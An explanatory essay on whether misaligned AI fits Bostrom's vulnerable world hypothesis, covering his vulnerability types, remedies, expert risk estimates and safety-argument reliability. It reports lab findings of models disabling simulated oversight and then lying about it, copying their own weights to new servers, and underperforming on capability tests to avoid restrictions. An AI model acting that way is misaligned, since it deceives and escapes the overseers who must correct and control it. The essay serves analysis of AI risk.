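# Misaligned AI and the vulnerable world hypothesis: which type of vulnerability it is and which remedies follow

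## What does the vulnerable world hypothesis claim?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has by then acquired far stronger policing, far stronger global governance, or both. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, named the idea and gave it its standard form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He sorted the inventions that might have this effect into four types and argued that the remedy depends on the type. He mentioned artificial intelligence as one possible source of such an invention, alongside biological weapons and swarms of killer drones.

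An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Suppose a company trains an AI agent to reduce the number of open customer complaints, and the agent learns to close complaints without resolving them. The number falls, but not in the way the company intended. This agent could do little damage, but the worry is about systems capable enough to cause devastation. Deployment means putting an AI system to use with real access and permissions, including inside the company that built it. A misaligned system could cause a disaster without anyone being malicious, if the people deploying it were careless, too sure of their tests, or under pressure to be first.

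Most of Bostrom's examples are nuclear, and the hypothesis is easiest to follow from those.

### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technique. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of gray (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he sees little sign that humanity has been careful about what it invents. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Bostrom uses "technology" broadly to include scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as well as machines.

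Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment shows what a black ball might look like. Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult and expensive to produce. This is a fact of physics that nobody knew when Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

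Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have to tell them why, which would spread the knowledge. If he told them nothing, they would carry on and discover it themselves. Even if he enlisted Einstein, reached President Roosevelt, and the United States banned nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories, the secret would get out. The dismissed physicists would wonder why the ban existed, and some would work it out. Laboratory staff would leak information, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently. The government could then try to remove the ingredients instead, but glass, metal and batteries are everywhere.

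Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious would destroy many cities. In the more hopeful version, governments confiscate glass and batteries, punish possession with measures as harsh as execution on the spot, and keep whole communities under strict surveillance. In the darker version, societies break into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb. Even then, the knowledge could survive, or a recovering civilization could rediscover it. Szilard and the officials in this story behave fairly sensibly throughout, but they fail because the bomb is so easy to make.

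### The exact statement

The vulnerable world hypothesis claims that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", "unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi ...".

The hypothesis is conditional on technological development continuing and on the world staying organized roughly as it is now. Someone who accepts it can therefore still expect civilization to survive if one of those two things changes in time. Bostrom uses "stabilization" to mean changing the world's default condition enough to keep a vulnerability from ending in catastrophe. A vulnerability can also close without stabilization, for instance if someone invents an affordable defense, or stay open forever if no defense is possible.

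The "semi-anarchic default condition" is Bostrom's name for the present world order, and it has three features.

The first is a limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. For example, people still commit murder even though states try to prevent it.

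The second feature is a limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to protect global commons such as the atmosphere or to solve global coordination problems, in which each state does what suits it and all of them end up worse off. This lack is most serious where states see vital national security interests at stake. Bostrom points to nuclear disarmament as an example. Both superpowers knew the danger throughout the Cold War, but several decades of effort produced only limited cuts.

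The third feature is diversity of motives. The world has many actors, both individuals and states, with a wide and recognizably human range of motives. Many of them act largely out of perceived self-interest, for money, power, status, comfort or convenience. A few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use the word "anarchy" for the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom's term also covers limited control within states, since even a well-run state cannot fully control what small groups do on its territory. The prefix "semi-" indicates that anarchy is a matter of degree at both levels.

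"Devastation" means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. This is far worse than any disaster of the past century. Bostrom notes that the two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and that world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. He also defines a stricter version, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis, on which the default outcome is the extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent blighting of its future. He works with the lower threshold because he is asking whether the consequences of leaving the world as it is would be bad enough to outweigh the objections to drastic remedies, and a disaster can be that bad while leaving most people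 alive.

### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Type | What makes the world vulnerable | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, so that even adequately coordinated actors would use it and cause devastation by mistake | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment starts a process that converts the planet into strange matter |
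| Type-1 | Destruction becomes so easy that a few ill-intentioned individuals or small groups bring about devastation | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a nuclear bomb from household materials |
| Type-2a | A few powerful actors can cause devastation and have incentives to act in ways that cause or risk it | "Safe first strike": whichever nuclear power attacks first escapes retaliation |
| Type-2b | A great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up to devastation | "Worse global warming": the climate is several times more sensitive to emissions than it really is |

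A Type-1 vulnerability depends on rare motives in a very large population. Hardly anybody wants to blow up a city, but if millions of people can, some of them will. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and cannot be deterred. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. The more destruction a single use causes, the less easy the weapon has to be to use. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, that might fall short of a civilizational vulnerability, since most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after one release, the threshold would be met, because a single success anywhere would be enough.

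Neither variety of Type-2 vulnerability requires unusual motives, because the incentives would tend to lead ordinary actors in the same position to make the same destructive choice. The varieties differ in how much each actor can do alone. In Type-2a, one actor's decision can be enough to cause the destruction. The common belief during the Cold War was that neither superpower could destroy all of the other's missile submarines in a first attack, so an attacker had to expect retaliation. Bostrom notes that this belief may have been wrong, since a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled a period when the United States knew where every Soviet submarine was. The "safe first strike" scenario removes even the expectation of retaliation, because submarines are easy to track, a nuclear explosion destroys other warheads over a much wider radius, and nobody can detect a launch in time to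 respond. Each side then has reason to strike first, even if both would prefer that neither did. In Type-2b, each actor contributes very little to the harm. For example, each driver or landowner adds slightly to global warming, which could destroy civilization if it reached 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3.

Bostrom's Type-2a category includes cases in which powerful actors do something that might devastate civilization because they have a strategic incentive to do it, even if they do not intend the harm. Their actions create a risk externality, meaning that everyone else bears part of the risk.

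In both Type-0 and Type-2a, the actors mean no harm. Bostrom separates the two by asking whether the key actors would still have gone ahead if they had been adequately coordinated. If they would have, wrongly believing that the benefits outweighed the harms, the vulnerability is Type-0 and the cause is bad luck or a mistake in the analysis. If they went ahead only because they could not trust one another to hold back, it is Type-2a. An accident can therefore be either type. The absence of malice does rule out Type-1 as Bostrom defines it, since that type requires people who are willing to destroy.

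### Four routes to stabilization

The hypothesis makes devastation depend on continued technological development and on the default condition, so anyone who wants to prevent it has to change one or the other. Bostrom lists four ways:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives, so that there is no longer a large population with the usual human range of them.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
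4. Establish effective global governance.

Bostrom thinks the first two hold only limited promise. A general halt to technology would require inventive activity to nearly stop everywhere in the world. He considers this unrealistic, and thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Narrower restraint makes more sense to him, such as discouraging research on laser isotope separation, a technique that could make weapons-grade uranium easier to produce. He also favors "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones so that the protection arrives first. This can provide extra time, which may be valuable, but it does not solve a lasting vulnerability, where defense remains much harder than destruction however long people work on it.

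Milan Ćirković disputes this pessimism about restriction in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objecting that Bostrom treats technological change as essentially random, like a blind draw. He argues that technologies grow out of neighboring ones by traceable steps. Researchers could therefore map the "tech tree", a video game term for a diagram of which inventions lead to which, and find the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. He compares this to repairing a car, which looks hopeless "in its general form" to a driver who knows nothing about engines but is routine for a mechanic.

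The objection has some force against the bare metaphor, but Bostrom amends the metaphor. He suggests imagining balls whose texture gives a clue to their color, and strings that tie some balls to others. His advice on laser isotope separation also presupposes that people can recognize some dangers in advance. He and Ćirković differ mainly over how much people can foresee. Ćirković offers the map as an addition to Bostrom's framework and concedes that some threats, especially those that work through society and public debate, may be extremely hard to predict. Even with a good map, policing and governance would still be needed to keep every laboratory and state off the marked branch.

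Changing motives is least promising for Type-1 vulnerabilities. If one person with the technology and the will can destroy civilization, shrinking the apocalyptic residual doesn't help unless it reaches zero. If more people are needed, the gain is still small. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual might remove only 5 or 10 per cent of Type-1 risk, because nobody knows how destructive the next such technology will be. The number of attackers needed for devastation could fall anywhere in a range of several powers of ten, each about equally likely, and halving the residual helps only if that number lies between the residual's new size and its old one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5 per cent of a range of six powers of ten and 10 per cent of a range of three.

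Moral improvement would also do little to protect against a Type-2b vulnerability. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of their yearly income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt that many people. If a great moral improvement doubled the temptation people could resist, from 1 to 2 per cent of income, it would avert disaster only in the narrow range of cases where the private gain falls between those two figures.

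Bostrom is more hopeful about changing motives in Type-2a, because there are few actors. The "safe first strike" scenario would be much less alarming if the rival powers regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. Moving a few governments in that direction is difficult, but he thinks it is easier than reforming nearly everyone in the apocalyptic residual. He concludes that changing motives could usefully supplement other measures but would give only very partial protection by itself.

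The remaining remedies are preventive policing and global governance, which Bostrom regards as filling two separate gaps. Preventive policing within states would have to stop any individual or small group, including people whom no punishment deters, from carrying out a highly illegal act. Bostrom illustrates its strongest form with the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag that records them continuously. Global governance would have to make states join and keep an agreement even when they have strong incentives not to. Type-1 vulnerabilities chiefly require policing, and Type-2a vulnerabilities chiefly require governance. Some cases require both, for instance when a state could police a dangerous technology at home but refuses to. Bostrom argues that with both in place, the world could withstand most vulnerabilities and safely continue to develop new technology.

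### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He argues that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for mass surveillance and world government, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He also gives reasons against them, including that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views, and that a world government that fell into the wrong hands might never permit an alternative. He does not judge which side is stronger. For practical purposes, he suggests starting with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely, such as closer oversight of certain biological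 laboratories.

Some critics nevertheless read the paper as advocacy. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, in the 2024 edition of *Democratising Risk*, write that it "argues for the need for" extreme and ubiquitous surveillance, which an authoritarian state could take over. They anticipate the reply that Bostrom was only speculating, and answer that he published in a policy journal and promoted the idea in a TED talk with more than 2.5 million views, on a popular podcast and in a magazine essay. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, likewise describe Bostrom as advocating extensive exceptional measures, and see the paper as uncritically embracing the logic of security.

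The text supports the narrower reading. Its policy summary ties surveillance to what civilization would need for a general capacity to deal with black balls that put mass destruction within anyone's reach, and Bostrom says outright that he offers no judgment on the overall balance. In a discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay opposing the proposal, its author accepted that Bostrom argues *pro tanto* but maintained that the narrower claim is wrong too. Critics can point to Bostrom's warning that waiting until a danger is plainly visible may mean acting too late, and to his discussion of building the capacity for intrusive surveillance in advance and holding it in reserve. He also says that the paper contains "almost nothing" about the potential downsides of stronger policing and governance, because they are already well known.

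## Does misaligned AI count as a vulnerability in the hypothesis's sense?

Under Bostrom's definition, a technology must meet three requirements to count as a vulnerability. First, it must make the devastation of civilization possible at some level of capability that people will eventually reach. Second, devastation must then be extremely likely for as long as the world stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. Third, leaving that condition must be enough to prevent the devastation. Misaligned AI plausibly meets the first requirement and, with some exceptions, the third. Whether it meets the second depends mainly on how hard it is to align very capable systems, and experts disagree widely about the danger.

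### Could misaligned AI devastate civilization?

Most accounts of how it could happen involve loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only by making extreme sacrifices. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) identifies three factors that would allow this. The systems must have capabilities that let them undermine human control, such as hiding their actions from monitors, carrying out long plans and continuing to run when people try to shut them down. They must also tend to use those capabilities against human intentions, which misalignment could cause. Finally, people must deploy them where they can do harm, for example with permission to run code or make payments in systems that control electricity or finance.

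In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of these capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Models that researchers had told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Researchers presented some files to one model as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and it copied them to new servers. But these were laboratory results, and the agents of the time often lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

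That judgment was bound to become outdated quickly, since Bengio and colleagues also report that the length of tasks that agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By September 2026, Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually.

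*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 experimental studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. The paper rates each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. It concludes that loss of control is "weakly plausible", a phrase that describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the event. Strategic deception had the broadest support, though the prompts were often so artificial that a model might only have been matching a familiar pattern. The two available studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results.

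The two reviews differ on situational awareness, a system's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. Uuk and colleagues rate situational awareness "weakly implausible" because the soundest study they reviewed found evidence against it, and the studies that supported it could not distinguish self-knowledge from memorized text. Their review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and they warn that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities both realistically and responsibly.

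The limits of present systems cannot refute the first condition, because the hypothesis concerns capabilities that people will reach at some point. A critic would have to argue that AI will never become capable enough to cause devastation, which some experts believe, as Bengio and colleagues note. Others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behavior in time, but that affects the likelihood of devastation more than its possibility. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies ways in which AI could lead to the death of almost everyone, and presents them as possibilities that people can work to avoid. Misaligned AI probably meets the first condition, which requires only that devastation be possible.

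### Would devastation be extremely likely?

If alignment is fairly easy, the methods companies already use to make their products behave would also work on much more capable systems, and failures would be small enough to notice and fix. A careless company might still cause accidents, but devastation would not be the default outcome. If alignment is hard, ordinary methods would tend to produce systems that behave well in tests but pursue other aims once they have real power. With several developers and nobody able to restrain them all, someone would probably deploy such a system eventually, and devastation could then be extremely likely.

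Small experiments already show how training can go wrong. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old location instead. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Bengio and colleagues, who describe both cases, say it is unclear whether existing research directions will be enough as systems become more capable.

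According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Christiano expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything) if they build it "without more robust alignment", and he says most people "could" then die. His prediction about losing control assumes that alignment does not improve, and he presents the deaths only as a possibility, so he does not claim that devastation is extremely likely.

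Surveys of experts give fairly low figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collected forecasts between May 19 and June 10, 2026. One question concerned an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
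|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The rapid scenario matters more here because the hypothesis assumes that technology keeps developing. The panel's threshold of 10 per cent of humanity is slightly lower than Bostrom's 15 per cent.

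A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers included a question on how probable it was that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey lists similar medians for other versions of the question, including one of 10 per cent.

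Individual estimates vary much more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, 10 to 20 per cent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and 99.99 per cent from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers such an outcome much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton says anyone who gives a number like this is "just making a wild guess".

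The second condition concerns what would happen if policing and governance stayed as limited as they are, and none of these figures measures exactly that. They may be too high for misaligned AI alone, because they include catastrophes in which people use AI as a weapon. They may also be too low, because respondents estimated what they expect to happen without assuming that protection stays the same. Some of the panel's forecasters thought that smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

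Even with those allowances, a risk of 5 or 20 per cent is not "extremely likely" on any ordinary reading. But people can arrive at the same figure from different beliefs. One expert might think there is a 10 per cent chance that alignment is hard, in which case devastation is 95 per cent likely, and a 90 per cent chance that it is easy, in which case devastation is 0.5 per cent likely. The overall risk is then 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.005, or about 10 per cent. Another expert might think the risk is 10 per cent however hard alignment is, because so much depends on luck.

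The expert who is unsure about alignment gives the vulnerable world hypothesis, as applied to AI, a 10 per cent chance of being true, while the expert who blames luck thinks it is false. Bostrom argues that the more likely the hypothesis is to be true, the stronger the reason for drastic remedies. His argument therefore gives the first expert some reason to want them and the second none, although both see the same overall danger. The one practical difference between them is that research might show whether alignment is hard, and the first expert could then support drastic remedies only if it is.

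A restated hypothesis could cover any technology that makes devastation substantially probable, say 5 per cent or more. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, makes a similar move in *Which Future?* (2026), where he prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is instead of whether it is vulnerable. He points out that the great powers could not have caused human extinction in 1900 but plausibly could have by 1960, at enormous expense, and that bioengineering now plausibly allows smaller actors to cause world-changing destruction.

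On many experts' estimates, misaligned AI would meet the restated hypothesis. Nuclear weapons might meet it too, so the term "black ball" would lose some of its meaning. The case for extreme remedies would also be weaker. If devastation is nearly certain, a world government with a 20 per cent chance of ending just as badly is a clear improvement, but if the risk is 5 per cent, the same government makes matters worse. Less extreme remedies could still prevent many deaths in expectation. In a world of eight billion people, Bostrom's threshold corresponds to 1.2 billion deaths, so a 5 per cent risk means 60 million expected deaths. That total could grow if developers took the risk repeatedly.

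Bostrom's types are less demanding than his hypothesis in this respect. His definition of Type-1 requires devastation to be extremely likely, but his definition of Type-2a requires only that powerful actors are able to cause it and have incentives to use that ability. One of his Type-2a examples is a version of the Manhattan Project in which scientists calculate a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion will ignite the atmosphere, and their leaders test the bomb anyway for fear that Germany will get it first. It therefore makes sense to ask which type misaligned AI belongs to even if devastation is far from certain.

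### Would leaving the default condition prevent it?

People could prevent this kind of devastation without solving alignment by not deploying systems that they do not know to be safe. No one can currently enforce such restraint on every company and state, but a world with effective policing and governance could, so leaving the semi-anarchic default condition would in principle be enough. Enforcement would have to come before deployment, because a system that had already escaped human control might resist it.

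One exception is that the enforcers themselves might approve a system they wrongly believed was safe. Better coordination would then only make everyone follow the same bad decision. Bostrom calls this situation Type-0, and it is the only one of his four definitions that leaves out the semi-anarchic default condition.

Gradual change could also defeat enforcement. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people could lose control as AI systems slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. An authority watching for dangerous deployments might then find no single deployment to forbid.

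### Is a misaligned AI a tool or an actor?

Bostrom defines his types of vulnerability mainly by what people do with a technology and why. A critic could object that a misaligned AI is not a tool that people use, because it makes plans and acts on them, including plans nobody asked for. If the AI itself is the dangerous actor, a typology of human motives and incentives seems not to cover it.

The natural reply is that we should classify the human decision to deploy the AI. Bengio and colleagues include deployment by people among their three factors, and the people who decide have familiar motives, such as profit and rivalry. Bostrom's scheme also covers harm that continues without further human action. In his "surprising strangelets" scenario, nobody directs the strange matter that consumes the planet. A released pathogen also spreads by itself.

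But unlike strange matter, an AI system can affect the decision to deploy it. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that higher scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment. Developers who rely on misleading test results are still making a human decision, so the reply still holds, but they are more likely to make an honest mistake.

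The reply also requires a broad definition of deployment, because a system might escape control during training or testing, before anyone has decided to release it. Counting internal use as deployment covers many such cases. In the others, the act to classify is the decision to train the system. If humans lose control gradually, the act may be a long series of small decisions rather than a single one.

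The typology classifies human decisions, so it can help explain why people would release a dangerous AI system and how to stop them, but it offers little guidance on dealing with the system afterwards. The default condition describes a population of actors with recognizably human motives, and police and diplomats rely on being able to deter or bargain with such actors. A misaligned AI system might not respond to deterrence or bargaining.

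### Are "recipes for ruin" the greater danger?

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) accepts that a misaligned superintelligence could take over, but he thinks it is a mistake to treat this as the central danger. He argues that the underlying problem is the power that such systems confer, whether people or the systems themselves wield it. He is most concerned about "recipes for ruin", technologies capable of ending humanity that are cheap and easy to make. Candidates include an engineered virus and mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones and which immune systems might fail to recognize. Working on such things now takes considerable expertise and resources, but superintelligent AI could discover them much faster and help people without that expertise to make them.

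Nielsen doubts that alignment would prevent this. A company can train its AI to refuse requests for a deadly virus, but the understanding of biology that helps a system design medicines also helps it design pathogens. Militaries and open-source groups would draw the line between safe and dangerous knowledge in different places. People can also remove the restrictions. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen compares aligning a powerful AI system to making matches "safe". Societies control fire chiefly by changing what surrounds the match, through building materials, fire codes and alarms. He quotes an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on such protection in 2014.

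Nielsen also argues that alignment work may make the danger worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, made ChatGPT much more polite and contributed to its commercial success. That success helped start a race toward superintelligence. Nielsen calls this kind of work "market-supplied safety" because companies have commercial reasons to pay for it. He would put additional effort into institutions and defenses outside the companies, including surveillance with built-in protections for the people being watched.

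The history of ChatGPT supports part of this argument, because it suggests that alignment methods can make AI more profitable and so speed up its development. But it does not show that these methods increase total risk, since they may also make loss of control less likely, and Nielsen grants that they reduce some kinds of risk.

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's, objected that if a single AI system is going to become dominant, alignment is the goal. Nielsen replied that alignment is a subsidiary goal and that the market is likely to supply plenty of it. That reply assumes companies will pay for the kind of alignment that prevents a takeover. A company profits immediately from a polite and helpful model, but it has a much weaker commercial reason to look for a hidden aim that would affect the system's behavior only after it had become powerful.

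Developers might also align AI systems to more than their users' wishes, for instance by training them not to develop technologies that human institutions cannot yet manage. The dangers of a technology are sometimes foreseeable. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction years before anyone discovered fission, and biologists have warned about mirror bacteria that nobody has yet made. Such restrictions would not fully answer Nielsen, who expects other developers to build systems without them, but the outcome would then depend partly on whether developers can agree to adopt them.

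A misaligned AI could also take control without any new destructive technology. Companies and governments might put AI systems in charge of robots, factories, power grids and payments because the systems do the work well. If those systems later acted together against people, they could cut off food and electricity with equipment they already controlled. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about smaller AI-driven disasters, those that kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, the forecasters most often expected errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, and mentioned deliberate weaponization less often.

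Nielsen argues that the AI would itself be a kind of recipe for ruin, which makes loss of control a special case of his broader argument. Such an AI fits Bostrom's definition better than Nielsen's own. In a postscript from June 2025, Nielsen acknowledges that Bostrom's hypothesis does not require the dangerous technology to be cheap or easy to make, and that his own version is more extreme. He also grants that the first superintelligence will probably be extremely expensive, although he expects cheap ones to follow.

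The two dangers belong in different places in Bostrom's typology. A cheap virus recipe is a Type-1 vulnerability, because it leads to devastation only if somebody is willing to use it. An expensive AI system that a well-meaning company puts in charge of infrastructure can cause devastation even if nobody intends harm. The remedies also differ. Training AI systems to obey their users reliably would reduce the danger from misalignment, but a doomsday cult could still ask an obedient system for a virus recipe.

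## Could careful, well-coordinated developers still deploy misaligned AI by mistake?

A company under no pressure from rivals could test an AI system carefully and still deploy it misaligned because the tests missed something. If devastation followed, the vulnerability would be Type-0, Bostrom's category for disasters that better coordination would not have prevented. He illustrates the category with two American nuclear tests.

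### Trinity and Castle Bravo

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, realized that a nuclear explosion would produce temperatures never before reached on Earth. The heat might conceivably start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or oceans and end almost all life. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, informed his superior and ordered calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, confirmed this in 1945. Bostrom notes that a 1946 report on the question still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

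In 1954 American scientists got a different calculation wrong. They expected Castle Bravo, a test of an early hydrogen bomb on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, to release the energy of about 6 megatons of TNT, and 8 at most, but it released 15. The bomb contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had assumed that only lithium-6 would add to the explosion, but lithium-7 added even more. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Nielsen says he is glad that the physicists made their mistake about lithium rather than about whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

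Bostrom combines the two tests into an imaginary disaster he calls "Castle Bravissimo". In it, a nuclear explosion can ignite the atmosphere, and this is as easy to overlook as the behavior of lithium-7 was. Life on Earth would then have ended in 1945, even though the scientists had thought of the danger and checked for it.

He then changes one detail, which produces the version with a known 1 per cent chance of ignition. The scientists in this version also know that they need another ten years of study to settle the matter. The 1 per cent would describe their ignorance, since the atmosphere either would ignite or would not. Bostrom presumes that the project's leaders would have wanted all of humanity to wait the ten years. But they could not make Germany wait. (According to Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler,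 which may have made Hitler less keen on the bomb. The Americans could not have counted on that.)

In both versions the world ends by accident, but in the second the scientists know about the danger and go ahead because of their rivals. Bostrom defines Type-0 in terms of "inadvertent" devastation, so to exclude the second version he stipulates that "inadvertent" means the disaster came from bad luck and not from a failure to coordinate.

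He therefore separates Type-0 from Type-2a by asking whether adequately coordinated actors would still have gone ahead. We can call this the coordination test. An agreement with Germany could have prevented the disaster in the second version of the story, but such an agreement would not have helped if everyone had calculated that the bomb was safe.

In a note, Bostrom also describes Type-0 as the limiting case of Type-1, in which the number of ill-intentioned people needed to cause devastation falls to zero. "Normally responsible actors" cause it after giving the technology an ordinary amount of scrutiny. A developer who means no harm but skips the usual safety tests is therefore a poor example of Type-0.

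### How far can anyone trust a safety argument?

Bostrom's clearer example of Type-0 is the "surprising strangelets" scenario, in which a physics experiment destroys the planet. Ordinary matter contains two types of quark, and strange matter also contains a third. Some physicists have speculated that strange matter might be more stable than ordinary matter and able to convert atomic nuclei into more of itself. If a particle collider produced a negatively charged strangelet, a small clump of strange matter, it might attract nuclei and grow until it had converted the whole Earth.

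Physicists consider this extremely unlikely. They have also given very low probabilities for a collider creating a black hole that swallows the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup> for such an event at the Large Hadron Collider.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take figures like these at face value. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X means that the catastrophe happens, A means that the argument is sound, and ¬A means that it is flawed, then the full probability is:

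P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

The first term covers the case in which the experts are right, and the second covers the case in which they have made a mistake. Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe if it is. The full risk is then:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

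This is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a more precise version of the same calculation would hardly change it.

A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The 1 per cent figure is much harder to justify. In a similar example, Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand instead, which gives a total of about one in a million, and they acknowledge that people have very little idea what the figure should be.

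The strangelet debate produced a real example of a flawed safety argument. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, physicists argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space, and that if these produced dangerous strangelets, they would have destroyed stars that still exist. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this analysis. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, vastly higher than the risk the analysis reported.

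Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a flaw in the wider safety argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year. The flaw turned out not to matter, but the collider's operators had not known that.

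The formula makes little difference to estimates of the general risk from AI, which many experts already put at several per cent. It matters more when a developer is judging a particular system. Suppose a company's tests suggest that a new system has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the tests are misleading, and a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe if they are, the overall risk is about one in a thousand. I made these numbers up, but they show why the company's decision should depend much more on how far it can trust its tests than on the figure they produce.

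### Can a misaligned system pass careful tests?

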